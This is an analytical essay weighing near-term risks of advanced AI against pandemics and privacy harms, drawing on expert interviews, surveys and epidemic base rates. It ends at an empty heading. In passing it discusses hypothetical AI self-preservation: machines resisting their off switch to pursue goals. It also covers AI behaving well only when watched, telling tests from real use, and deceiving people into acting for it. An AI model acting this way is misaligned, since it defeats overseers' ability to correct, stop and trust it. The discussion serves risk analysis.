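# Are the near-term risks of advanced AI smaller than those of pandemics and privacy harms?

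## What is being compared, and over what period

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), pandemics and the loss of privacy compete for the same public money, legislative time and, to some extent, experts. Some computer scientists think AI deserves less worry than pandemics and lost privacy over the next few decades. This view can be tested as the claim that biological risks and privacy harms are larger than the risks of very capable AI over that period.

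The comparison with pandemics and the comparison with privacy harms come from different people and different years. According to Gyrodiot's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020), Alexander Kruel emailed researchers questions about AI risk between 2011 and 2013 and published the replies on his own site and on LessWrong, a community blog. In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, thought nuclear or biological weapons were more likely than AI to cause a disaster for humanity. Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, considered microbiology and climate more likely routes to extinction. Michael Littman, who works on machines that learn by trial and error, told Kruel in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* that among the dangers from science he feared high-energy physics experiments most, then biological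 agents, and AI much less. None of the three compared AI with privacy harms.

Privacy came into the argument in 2023, after the best-known public comparison of AI with other dangers. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside work on other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and a succinct text might help, as they explained in a preamble reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

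The sentence is so short that it gives no probability or date and leaves out privacy. It also concerns the priority the risk should get, whereas the press release's headline, which put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", concerns its size. Someone who thought an AI catastrophe was far less likely than a pandemic could have signed the sentence and still objected to the headline.

Four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, replied in an essay for the magazine *Noema* that extinction by a superintelligent machine should not be a global priority alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemic prevention. They wanted regulators to attend to mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse of AI. Their position is close to the whole claim that the near-term risks of advanced AI are smaller than those of pandemics and privacy harms.

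### The three hazards

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, or come close enough to carry out long tasks alone. Much of the debate concerns something stronger. Richards and colleagues write about superintelligence, a machine better than people at almost any cognitive task, and about the automated mines, chip factories and power stations it would need before it could do without people. Even if they are right about superintelligence, a weaker system that can work its way through a hospital's computer network for a week without supervision may still pose a risk.

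Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Misuse requires a capable tool and someone willing to do harm with it, and there have always been such people. Loss of control requires a different kind of evidence, because the system itself must act against its operators' intentions and be able to continue. Malfunctions do not fit neatly into either category. Richards and colleagues imagine AI inside a nuclear strike system behaving unexpectedly, and they think flawed, not very intelligent systems are more likely to cause such an accident than superintelligent ones. Their example counts as loss of control only if nobody can intervene in time.

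A catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, with the threshold set by some writers at a million deaths and by others at a tenth of humanity. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. COVID-19 killed several million people, which meets the lower threshold for a catastrophe, but it came nowhere near causing extinction. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists vast numbers of deaths, a dystopian world and the disempowerment of humanity among the catastrophes other than extinction. Permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

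A natural pandemic begins when a naturally occurring pathogen starts to spread among people, often after a jump from animals. An engineered pandemic begins with a pathogen that people made or modified, whether it escapes by accident or someone releases it on purpose. An unmodified virus that leaks from a laboratory freezer fits neither description well. Forecasters can estimate the risk of natural pandemics from a base rate, which is how often they have happened in the past. Engineered pandemics have hardly any record, so forecasters must reason from what is technically possible, much as they do for AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Risk*, engineered pathogens could kill more people or spread more easily than natural ones.

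Privacy harm is injury from the collection, inference, exposure or use of personal information, including the loss of freedom under surveillance. It ranges from one stolen medical record to a police state. A leaked record injures a particular person, who may be able to identify the loss and sue over it. Society-wide surveillance also affects people whom officials never single out. Richards and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which lets authorities track individuals and limit basic freedoms. Someone who knows that such cameras cover a square may stay away from a protest there. Even a million leaked records would not add up to this loss of freedom, which a government can cause without leaking anything.

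### Four meanings of "smaller"

One risk can be smaller than another in that it is less likely, does less damage when it happens, has a lower expected harm, or deserves less additional funding. Expected harm is the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, summed over all outcomes. How much additional funding a risk deserves also depends on how much difference the money would make.

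Suppose a town lies below an old dam. In this invented example, house fires will almost certainly kill about 50 people over twenty-five years, one or two at a time. Over the same period, the dam has a 1% chance of bursting, which would kill 10,000. A burst is much less likely than a fatal fire but much more severe, and its expected toll is 100 deaths against 50. But engineers have already made the easy repairs, so another million dollars would lower the chance of a burst only from 1% to 0.99%, saving one life on average. Spending the same amount on smoke alarms would save ten. The council should therefore buy the alarms, even though the dam is the greater danger in expected deaths. If nobody had ever inspected the dam, the money might well be better spent there.

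The burst is a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very severe outcome. AI, pandemics and privacy all have tail risks. For privacy, the tail risk is something like a surveillance state that its citizens can no longer vote out. Comparing the tail risk of one hazard with an ordinary year of another, such as extinction by AI with a series of data breaches, does little to show which risk is larger.

People who call AI the smaller risk mean different things by it. Plaisted and Levesque compared probabilities. Littman reported what he was "most afraid of", and fear depends on both likelihood and severity. Richards and colleagues call extinction by AI very unlikely, but much of their argument is about where additional resources should go. They point out that governments can pass only so many laws in a year, and that societies spend relatively little on asteroid defence although an asteroid could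 end the species. They accept that extinction by AI is not impossible and want some research on it to continue.

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, made a similar argument in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to readers. He complained that regulators who spend time on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons are not spending it on data privacy rules. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends that policymakers give most of their time to more urgent AI risks for now, but treats protective measures as necessary once systems approach human intelligence. This advice concerns what to work on first and does not predict that the danger will stay small.

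So evidence against one version of the claim doesn't necessarily refute another. If an AI catastrophe were ten times likelier than Levesque thought, his ranking might be wrong, but the point about crowded legislative calendars would still have some force. And if work on AI safety proved cheap and effective, it could deserve funding even if his estimate of the odds were right.

### Five years, twenty-five years or a century

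"Near-term" has no agreed length. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about the five years from late 2025 to late 2030. They used a Delphi survey, which has several rounds so that experts can see each other's anonymous answers and revise their own. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, used a much longer period when he told Kruel that the chance of human extinction from AI was 0.01% "during the current century". A later version of Kruel's questionnaire specified a period of a hundred years. A period of twenty-five years, to about 2050, falls between the five-year period and these longer ones.

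Lengthening the period affects the three hazards differently. Privacy injuries happen every day, so their likelihood is close to certainty over any period and only the total grows. Natural pandemics are more like events with roughly the same chance of occurring each year. If a severe one had a steady 2% chance each year (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of at least one would be about 10% over five years, 40% over twenty-five and 78% by the end of the century. For AI, the yearly chance itself should change because the systems change.

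Littman's dates show how much the answer can depend on the period chosen. He gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2050, 50% by 2062 and 90% by 2112. By those estimates, such machines will most likely arrive after 2050 but before 2112. The choice of period would have mattered little to Littman, who put the chance of extinction near zero even if somebody built such a machine badly. But someone who shared his dates and not his confidence could accept the claim for the period up to 2050 and reject it for the period up to 2112.

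Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, reports that many experts think superhuman capabilities could arise in just a few years, though he adds that it could also take decades. If it takes only a few years, sceptics can't safely assume that AI poses the smaller risk even over a five-year period.

The starting date of a forecast also matters. Nilsson preferred to ask when machines would do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people, and he gave that a 10% chance by 2030. That date was nearly two decades away when he answered and is now about four years away. Anyone who quotes interviews from that time about the "coming decades" should check how much of that period has already passed.

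Everyone's forecasting credentials also count for less over long periods. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, and nobody has a comparable record for 2100. Since the claim is about decades, the fairest date to judge it by is around 2050. Five years is too short, and the end of the century is later than "near-term" ordinarily means.

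### Where to count an AI-aided pandemic

Suppose someone with little training uses an AI model to design a pathogen and releases it. The Center for AI Safety classifies this as malicious use of AI, because an assistant could give non-experts the directions and designs they lack. A health ministry would presumably classify it as a pandemic. Both are right, so whether AI ranks above or below pandemics can depend on which classification is used.

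Saeri and colleagues ran into the same difficulty within AI risk. They separated people's deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks from "dangerous capabilities", which can cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a system whose goals conflict with human ones. In a footnote they concede that an AI helping to make a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which treats AI-aided biological attack as plausible but not likely, reports the experts' estimates as a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from AI-enabled weapons, both assuming efforts to reduce the risk. The combined chance could be anywhere from 12%, if the experts had the same events in mind both times, to 24%, the sum of the two estimates.

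Privacy has a similar problem. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the website for the same survey, defines "loss of privacy" as covering systems that leak personal data or infer it without consent. It puts malicious surveillance in a separate entry with disinformation and propaganda. Counting only the privacy entry therefore leaves out state surveillance, while counting both includes much that is unrelated to privacy. The list also covers only AI risks, so it excludes natural pandemics and data breaches that involved no AI, and the survey cannot by itself rank AI against either.

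One way to divide the shared cases is to measure uplift, which is how much AI help raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with other available help, such as the internet. If a would-be attacker had a 2% chance of success with textbooks and a search engine and a 3% chance with an AI model (these numbers are also invented), one third of the danger would come from AI and the rest would exist anyway. This method fails when an attack needs both AI and cheap laboratory tools, because removing either one would remove the whole danger, so the method would attribute all of it to each. It is more honest to put AI-aided pandemics in a separate column.

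Richards and colleagues avoid most of this trouble because they compare pandemics only with a rogue superintelligence. They call mass death from the misuse of ordinary AI "a real possibility", so a reader can accept their conclusion and still worry a good deal about AI-aided pathogens.

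## The case that very capable AI is a minor risk for the coming decades

Most researchers who rank AI below other dangers are thinking of the risk that machines will escape human control. They make five main claims. First, human-level AI needs several ideas that nobody has had yet. Second, greater intelligence doesn't bring a proportional increase in power over the world. Third, engineers can build AI systems with ordinary safeguards, including an off-switch. Fourth, people who misuse AI are a more serious danger than AI acting on its own. Fifth, researchers can't do much useful safety work on machines that they can't yet describe.

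For a machine to cause a catastrophe on its own by 2050, somebody must build it, it must slip out of control, and it must have enough power to do great harm. The overall chance is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier ones have happened. With invented figures of 30%, 10% and 10%, the result is 0.3%. If the machine were certain to be built, the result would still be only 1%, so a sceptic could be wrong about the date and still conclude that the risk is small. But one mistake could make all three figures too low. Someone who underestimates how capable machines will become may also underestimate how hard they will be to stop. With figures of 80%, 40% and 40%, the result is about 13%.

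### Who has held this view

Early versions of these claims appear in Kruel's interviews. Plaisted, who thought nuclear or biological weapons were more likely than AI to bring disaster, said the problems of AI looked so difficult at the time that he wasn't worried. Levesque argued that other routes to extinction were so much more likely that people who survived all of them would find AI comparatively easy to survive. (This doesn't quite follow, because surviving a plague doesn't teach people how to control a machine.) Littman, who feared biological agents much more than AI, thought that if society collapsed, the cause would be human stupidity, not clever machines. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, saw no danger from clever AI, only from AI so bad that it killed people by accident.

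Kruel chose the experts himself. In the standard email, which Gyrodiot reproduces, he told them he was conducting an informal interview for a community blog. The replies show what some prominent researchers thought roughly a decade before ChatGPT, but they don't show how common those opinions were.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (August 2019), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, estimated a less than 1% chance that autonomous AI would become one of humanity's major problems within two hundred years. He also said he would be surprised if AI reached human level in all areas within fifty years.

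Slow progress alone can't explain such a low figure over two centuries. Davis gave no probability for human-level AI by 2219, but if he thought it was 50%, he must have put the chance of such AI becoming a major problem once it existed below about 2%. Most of his confidence must therefore come from his views on power and safeguards.

A ranking that puts both pandemics and lost privacy above AI is harder to find. In early 2022 Vael Gates, a researcher then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two large machine-learning conferences. *Interviews* reports that 11 of them raised the point that advanced AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks, and 17 said they worried more about misuse than about AI with the wrong goals. These counts don't show which other risks the 11 had in mind, or whether any mentioned privacy.

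Richards and colleagues come closest to comparing these risks. They list pandemics among the "more pressing matters outside of AI" and privacy among the present AI problems that would lose attention if preventing extinction became a global priority. But they don't rank the items on either list.

A much larger survey covers the privacy half of the comparison. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers to respond in mid-2024, and kept 4,260 completed responses. They asked what one thing about AI worried each person most, and 3,718 people wrote an answer. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, compared with 4.0% for privacy and 3% for existential risk.

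Privacy's lead is small. The researchers counted worries about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems do what people want and stay under their authority, as a separate 4.0%. A person worried about losing control of AI could have landed in either category. A respondent's greatest worry also doesn't show how large they think the risk is. Someone who gave extinction a 2% chance might still write "misinformation" because it was already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask about biological risks outside AI.

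The full ranking combines two separately held views, and evidence for one gives little support to the other. Some researchers rank biological dangers above AI, while others worry more about AI's present harms, including privacy harms, than about its speculative ones.

### Missing breakthroughs

In *Conversation with Michael Littman*, Jeff Kaufman (writing as jefftk, 2017) reports that Littman considered human-level AI far off. Littman expected people to build it eventually, but by "far off" he meant the amount of conceptual work remaining more than the number of years. He did not believe that researchers could get there with deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) unless they learned something new about how intelligence works. Working with deep learning had also made him less impressed by it. When he tried to replicate published results, he often found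 that they depended on a bunch of settings being in just the right range.

According to Davis, researchers didn't know how to give a computer basic common sense, how to represent the meaning of a sentence or a scene, or how learning works in general. He thought the field was not aiming at these problems, and that they would take decades to solve once it started working on them.

Many researchers still share part of this view. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. This is a weaker claim than Davis's, because someone who believes that scaling alone will fail could still expect researchers to discover next year what else is needed.

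Human-level AI is also hard to date because nobody knows how many breakthroughs remain or how often researchers will make them. If five remained, it would be thirty years away at one breakthrough every six years, but ten years away at one every two years. Estimates from Gates's interviewees varied accordingly. 75% thought humanity would build such AI at some point, and of those, 32% gave a date within fifty years, 40% between fifty and two hundred years, and 18% later than that. Some gave more than one answer, and 28% gave a very wide range.

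A better reply is that AI could be dangerous before it reaches human level. Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a gradual path in the podcast *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Each year, AI systems do some things that only people could do before. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most tasks, and the world may be full of other powerful systems. On this path, a machine could be a superb programmer and still understand a story less well than a ten-year-old does.

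Kruel's later questionnaire had already narrowed the question to when AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which leaves out much of what Littman and Davis considered the hard part. If that narrower ability is enough to cause a disaster, the lack of those breakthroughs gives less protection than it seems to.

### Intelligence and power

Davis disagreed mainly with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He thought both believed that "if you're smart enough you get to be God". As a counterexample, he imagined a genius from 2019 in a Neolithic village, where the villagers could kill the genius however much he knew.

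In a reply to Davis's earlier review of Bostrom's book, Rob Bensinger had imagined someone going a thousand years into the past and becoming enormously rich and powerful. Robert Long of AI Impacts recalled this in the 2019 interview as a claim about knowledge alone, but a note in the published transcript corrects him. Bensinger's traveller could take along any modern knowledge and technologies he wanted. A man with antibiotics, radios and a few crates of rifles is in a much better position than one who can only explain how they work.

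Neither story is a good model of an AI system. Davis's genius is alone, has one body and owns nothing, whereas a capable AI system may run as many copies, and people may have given it money, computers and staff. But it has no advantage like Bensinger's crates, because it works in a society that already has modern technology that others can use against it. How much power it gets depends a good deal on what people connect it to and whether anyone monitors it.

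Littman had a different reason to doubt that intelligence leads to power. He told Kruel that a machine couldn't make itself vastly more intelligent by introspection, because intelligence involves trying things in the world and seeing what works. He gave a human-level machine close to no chance of becoming superhuman within days and a 1% chance within five years. In a 2017 email to Kaufman, he added that it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a physical quantity like energy or gravity, which physicists can extrapolate to larger amounts. More computation might not produce more of whatever makes intelligence useful.

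The need for experiments surely slows a machine down, since a new drug takes months to test however clever its designer is. Testing is less of an obstacle in software, where a program can try a change and measure the result in minutes. But the sceptical position doesn't depend on Littman's low estimate. Nilsson, the AI pioneer, gave a 90% chance that machines able to do most human jobs would lead to superhuman ones within five years, yet he put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 0.01%. He must have thought that such machines would be safe, or that they would lack the means to kill everyone.

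Richards and colleagues go furthest in questioning whether AI has the means to cause human extinction. They point out that intelligence has rarely decided which species survive. In the Late Devonian, hundreds of millions of years ago, plants spread so quickly that they changed the atmosphere and may have helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of which were surely more intelligent than plants. When one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting, or altering the environment. AI doesn't yet threaten humans in any of these ways, because people supply its electricity and chips, it can't physically hunt, and people control its effect on the climate.

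They argue that a superintelligent machine would presumably recognise this dependence and so would want to keep people alive. That would change only if the economy were fully automated. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and people could intervene at each step towards full automation.

This is a good argument against extinction within a few decades, but a much weaker one against smaller disasters. An AI that needs electricians has a reason to keep them alive, but no particular reason to leave them free or to spare everyone else. It also doesn't need robots if it can get people to act for it by paying or deceiving them. Richards and colleagues consider the possibility of deception and recommend training people to resist AI manipulation, as companies already do for phishing emails. That would help, but phishing still succeeds at companies that train their staff against it.

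The Devonian example also supports the other side, because if plants could cause a mass extinction, something can be harmful without being intelligent. Davis made a similar point about robots that reproduce using few resources, which he compared to the rabbits introduced to Australia. He thought engineers should never build such robots, and that superintelligence would make them harder to build, not more dangerous. So doubts about the link between intelligence and power weaken only some disaster scenarios.

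### Safeguards and the off-switch

Davis called the problem of systems doing the wrong thing through incompetent design "a very large one". But engineers have long built bridges and aircraft on the assumption that parts will fail, and he thought they should do the same with AI. In particular, he didn't think it would be hard to give a machine an off switch that it can't block.

He allowed two exceptions. People may put a system in charge of something essential, such as a power grid, so that turning it off would do great harm. Or somebody may deliberately build a machine that nobody can turn off. Both exceptions matter, because useful systems tend to be put in charge of things that people depend on. A hospital that hands its scheduling, drug orders and records to one system may be afraid to turn it off, even if the off-switch works.

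The usual objection to relying on the off switch is that a machine with a goal will generally do worse at that goal if somebody turns it off, so a sufficiently capable one has a reason to prevent this, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. For example, an assistant that is supposed to win a contract by Friday is less likely to succeed if somebody turns it off on Thursday.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed making machines uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 10% chance of being worth −50 (these figures are invented). Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. If the machine waits, and an owner who knows which case it is stops only the harmful action, the expected value is 9, so the machine does better by leaving its off switch alone. If the machine is certain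 that the action is good, waiting gains nothing. If the owner wrongly stops 70% of good actions, waiting is worth only 2.7, which is less than 4, so the machine has a reason to act without waiting.

Davis thought proposals like Russell's were "too clever by half". In his view, any machine with human-like intelligence would need common sense, and a machine with common sense would see no point in turning the world into paperclips or committing mass murder to fetch the milk. Designers would only have to make sure that their machines avoided spectacularly foolish and evil acts, without settling the questions that have occupied philosophers for two thousand years.

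Here Davis confuses knowing what people want with caring about it. A fraudster knows that his victims want to keep their money. A machine could likewise know that its owner would hate a plan and carry it out anyway, if its training had rewarded something else.

Garfinkel still gives Davis some support. Engineers already train systems to do things that no one can specify precisely, such as recognising faces or flying helicopters, so he asks why machines shouldn't learn human preferences too. He is also wary of the claim that most possible goals would lead a machine to resist its owners. Most possible aeroplane designs would leave at least one window open, yet airlines don't fly with open windows. The risk depends on whether the design process favours safe designs.

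This is a fair objection to any argument that simply counts possible goals. But the aeroplane comparison is limited, because a machine's goals are much harder to inspect than an open window. Testers may reward a machine that behaves well only while they are watching. Garfinkel answers that designers would probably see milder versions of such deception first. Whether they would depends on how gradually the systems improve.

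Gates put both worries to the 97 researchers: that capable machines wouldn't do exactly what their designers intended, and that they would have a reason to avoid being shut off. The interviewees were fairly evenly split on each. Many who rejected the first expected ordinary AI development to solve the problem or testing to catch it before release. Those who rejected the second mostly said that designers wouldn't give a machine such goals or that people would supervise it. These reasons are close to Davis's, though many of the people giving them were new to the subject. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the field that studies the problem.

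Littman still held a version of this position in 2025, when he was Brown University's first associate provost for AI. In Amii's *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), a podcast summary from a Canadian AI institute, he says that people are in charge and that "programs are not in charge, they're programs". People do have authority over programs, but authority doesn't always prevent harm. A trading desk can lose a billion pounds in a morning even with a manager in charge.

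### Why slow adoption might limit the danger

The best-known recent version of the sceptical case comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a powerful general technology, like electricity, that people can and should keep as a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will change a great deal but think the changes will take decades. Much of their argument concerns what happens after a laboratory has built a better model.

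People who make this case separate four stages that are often lumped together. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, a few customers try these, and only later do the products spread through the economy. A breakthrough speeds up the first stage and may do little for the rest. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

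AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes are most serious. Courts, insurers and child-protection agencies use software to predict how individuals will behave. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most of it relies on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex machine learning is rare, and none of the software uses the designs behind modern chatbots. A major reason is safety, since officials have trouble trusting a model whose mistakes nobody can anticipate.

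Slow adoption could limit the danger. A model gets most of its power from what people let it do, so it can't empty a company's bank account if it has no access to it. Early failures also tend to happen where the stakes are low. If a system invents invoices while working for a small shop, a bank may hear about it before buying the same system. Slow adoption also gives lawmakers, insurers and engineers time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor find the story of a machine that turns the world into paperclips implausible, because a system that misread its instructions so badly would have failed at many smaller jobs before anyone gave it that much power.

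In 2020, Garfinkel made a similar point about gradual progress. If advanced systems spread through the economy over many years, he said, people should see smaller failures before world-destroying ones. But he added that warning isn't enough, since people have known about climate change for decades and still haven't dealt with it properly.

O'Donovan and colleagues interpret their survey as support for the normal-technology view, since the researchers they surveyed worried mostly about how people would use AI. The survey shows that this view is common among people who work on AI, but not that adoption will be slow.

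The argument from slow adoption is strongest for jobs and for AI in hospitals, courts and banks, where somebody has to approve each step. It is weaker for users who need no approval, such as criminals. If attackers adopt a new tool in a week and hospitals take five years to adopt the matching defence, slow adoption makes things worse. Safety depends on how quickly the fastest dangerous user adopts AI, which an average across the economy doesn't show.

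The company that builds a model has it before anyone else, and can use it to work on its own code and its next model without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. A successful trial in a small shop is evidence of safety in a bank only if the system behaves the same way in both. If the system can tell a trial from real use, years of good behaviour in small jobs are weaker evidence than they seem.

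Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, because a model usually can't determine what a request is for. An email that asks someone to open an attachment might be phishing or might be from the accounts department. Filters and browser protections can examine the message in its context, and they also work against human scammers. This approach seems right for email, but it's less reassuring where a single successful attack would be a disaster and the outside defences barely exist.

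### People as the main danger

Davis thought that without AI safety institutes or regulation there was a "sufficiently significant probability" of advanced AI becoming a serious threat, and that almost all of that probability came from bad actors. His estimate of under 1% applies only to machines that become a major problem by themselves. He called the chance of people causing serious harm with AI "fairly large". The problems he called urgent were fake news, autonomous weapons and hackers who take over every car connected to the internet.

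Davis's view supports the claim that runaway machines are a minor risk, but not the broader claim that very capable AI is a minor risk. If he is right, better AI still makes criminals and armies more dangerous, so attributing the danger to people instead of machines doesn't reduce the total.

Davis was confident about the technology but had a much lower opinion of the people who will use it. One of his exceptions to the off-switch argument was a malicious person who builds a machine that can't be turned off. Such misuse could lead to a loss of control, because once the machine is running, its builder may have no more control over it than anyone else. Davis also said he was amazed at how many people write harmful software purely out of mischief. He thought researchers should avoid building any machine that might be conscious, but he didn't know whether people would be wise enough to hold back.

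Misuse would still call for different remedies. Davis said politicians have to deal with bad human actors, as they do in every other field. Police or export controls may do more to stop a terrorist than research into machine goals would. That is a reason to redirect safety spending, but only a weak reason to cut it.

### Working on machines nobody can describe

Littman told Kaufman that nobody could work productively on the risk from superintelligence because so many breakthroughs were still to come. He worried that the people trying were making deductions that were consistent with one another but untested against the world. Kaufman summarised this concern as "Since we can't tell if that's progress, it probably isn't." Littman liked research on specifying what people want from a machine, and was doing some himself, but he valued it for its present uses.

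Kaufman then asked what Littman would work on if human-level AI needed only a lot more engineering and no new ideas. Littman found the question hard to consider because it was so far from what he believed. He thought loss of control probably still wouldn't be among the most urgent problems, though he wasn't very sure. His advice to wait therefore depended heavily on his belief that current methods would not be enough. If future systems turn out to be larger but similar to present ones, researchers can experiment on the present ones, and the case for waiting is much weaker.

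Richards and colleagues have a different reason for waiting. They think there will be warning, because a rogue machine could cause extinction only after someone had automated the whole economy, and everybody would see the new factories going up. Governments could then make AI risk a higher priority. This works only if the warning leaves enough time to prepare. If the factories took ten years to build and the safety research took fifteen, people who began the research when construction started would finish five years too late. Most dangers short of extinction also wouldn't give this kind of warning.

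Garfinkel accepts much of the sceptics' criticism but rejects their conclusion. He thinks the classic arguments rely on vague concepts such as "general intelligence" and on toy thought experiments, and that they often depend on sudden jumps in ability that nobody has good reason to expect. In 2020 he found the newer arguments more plausible, but many had appeared only in a couple of blog posts, and he was uneasy about people changing careers or giving away millions of dollars on that basis. He still supported the continued growth of AI safety research, according to Lempel and colleagues, because the field was neglected and had at least plausible ways to help.

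Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that people may disagree about the probability of extinction, but it would be so bad that it deserves special attention, if only to make sure that the probability really is tiny. A sceptic could accept this, since studying the risk might show that the sceptic is right.

Even if Littman was right about the state of research in 2017, that affects where funders should have put their next million, not how large the danger is. Funders also had a reason to revisit the question once the machines were easier to describe.

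## Pandemic risk with and without AI

Researchers who rank biological dangers above AI can point to pandemics that have already killed millions of people. Estimates of deaths from the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 range from 17 million to 100 million, and historians most often cite about 50 million. The range is wide because few countries kept good death records. Estimates for India, which probably lost more people than any other country, differ by millions.

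The toll of COVID-19 is uncertain too. Governments have reported about seven million deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO), but that count misses people who died without being tested. Epidemiologists therefore prefer to estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal year. For 2020 and 2021, the WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated 18.2 million for the same two years. Both figures include people who died of other illnesses because hospitals were full.

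Neither pandemic killed 10% of humanity, the higher of the two thresholds for a catastrophe. About 1.8 billion people were alive in 1918, so even 100 million deaths would have been less than 6% of the population.

### How often severe pandemics happen

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles a worldwide record of epidemics going back to 1600 and measures the intensity of each, defined as its average number of deaths per year divided by the world's population. A disease that killed eight million people a year in a world of eight billion would have an intensity of one in a thousand per year.

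Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now happens about once every 400 years on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 332 to 489 years. That is a 0.25% chance each year, or about 6% over twenty-five years. They put a person's lifetime chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 at about 38%. If the risk is constant over a seventy-five-year life, the chance is about 15% in any twenty-five years.

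These figures could rise, because environmental change is causing new diseases to spread from animals to people more often. The yearly chance of an extreme epidemic could triple in the coming decades. At triple the present rate, the chance of a pandemic as severe as the 1918 flu within twenty-five years would be about 17%.

Other forecasters give higher figures. Metabiota, a disease-modelling company, put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2.5% to 3.3% a year, or 47% to 57% over twenty-five years, in estimates published in 2021 by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. Fortune (2025) reported that Bill Gates, whose foundation works on infectious disease, put the chance of a natural pandemic within four years at 10% to 15%, or roughly 3% to 4% a year. He didn't say how deadly a pandemic he had in mind, so his estimate may include milder ones like the 2009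 swine flu, which killed far fewer people than COVID-19.

Marani and colleagues also found that the chance of an epidemic falls only slowly as its intensity rises. To use invented figures, if epidemics ten times as deadly were a fifth as common, they would account for twice as many expected deaths as the milder ones, even though most people would never see one. A few decades without a severe epidemic are therefore poor evidence that the risk is small.

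### What a base rate can and can't do

The forecasts for another COVID-19 differ by about a factor of four, while forecasts of human extinction from AI run from Nilsson's 0.01% to 10% or more. Pandemic forecasters have centuries of events to work with, so they can fit a method to the centuries before 1900 and check how well it predicts the twentieth. Nobody can test forecasts of a loss of control over AI this way. AI killed few people in past decades, but it was mostly much weaker then, so that record is poor evidence about the systems that worry people now.

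Even for pandemics, the past is an imperfect guide. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic like the 1918 influenza has varied between 0.27% and 1.75% since 1600. Averaging the rate over those four centuries would overestimate the present risk. Air travel and crowded cities could also make the next epidemic spread differently from the last.

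Laboratory accidents have a shorter and less complete record. An influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 was almost identical to one from around 1950, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. A medical photographer in Birmingham died of smallpox in 1978, after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in her building. Anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing after the 2003 outbreak had ended. *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, a round-up of biosecurity articles from Homeland Security News Wire, summarizes a *BMJ* history and describes leaks as "not uncommon".

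Only the 1977 strain clearly spread around the world, and scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. One pandemic from a laboratory in fifty years would suggest a rate of about 2% a year, and two would suggest 4%. If both had natural origins, the rate could still be several per cent a year, because fifty years without an event is a short record. Any base rate for laboratory pandemics therefore depends on how two historical disputes are settled, and even then it would rest on very few cases.

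### Why natural pandemics probably won't cause extinction

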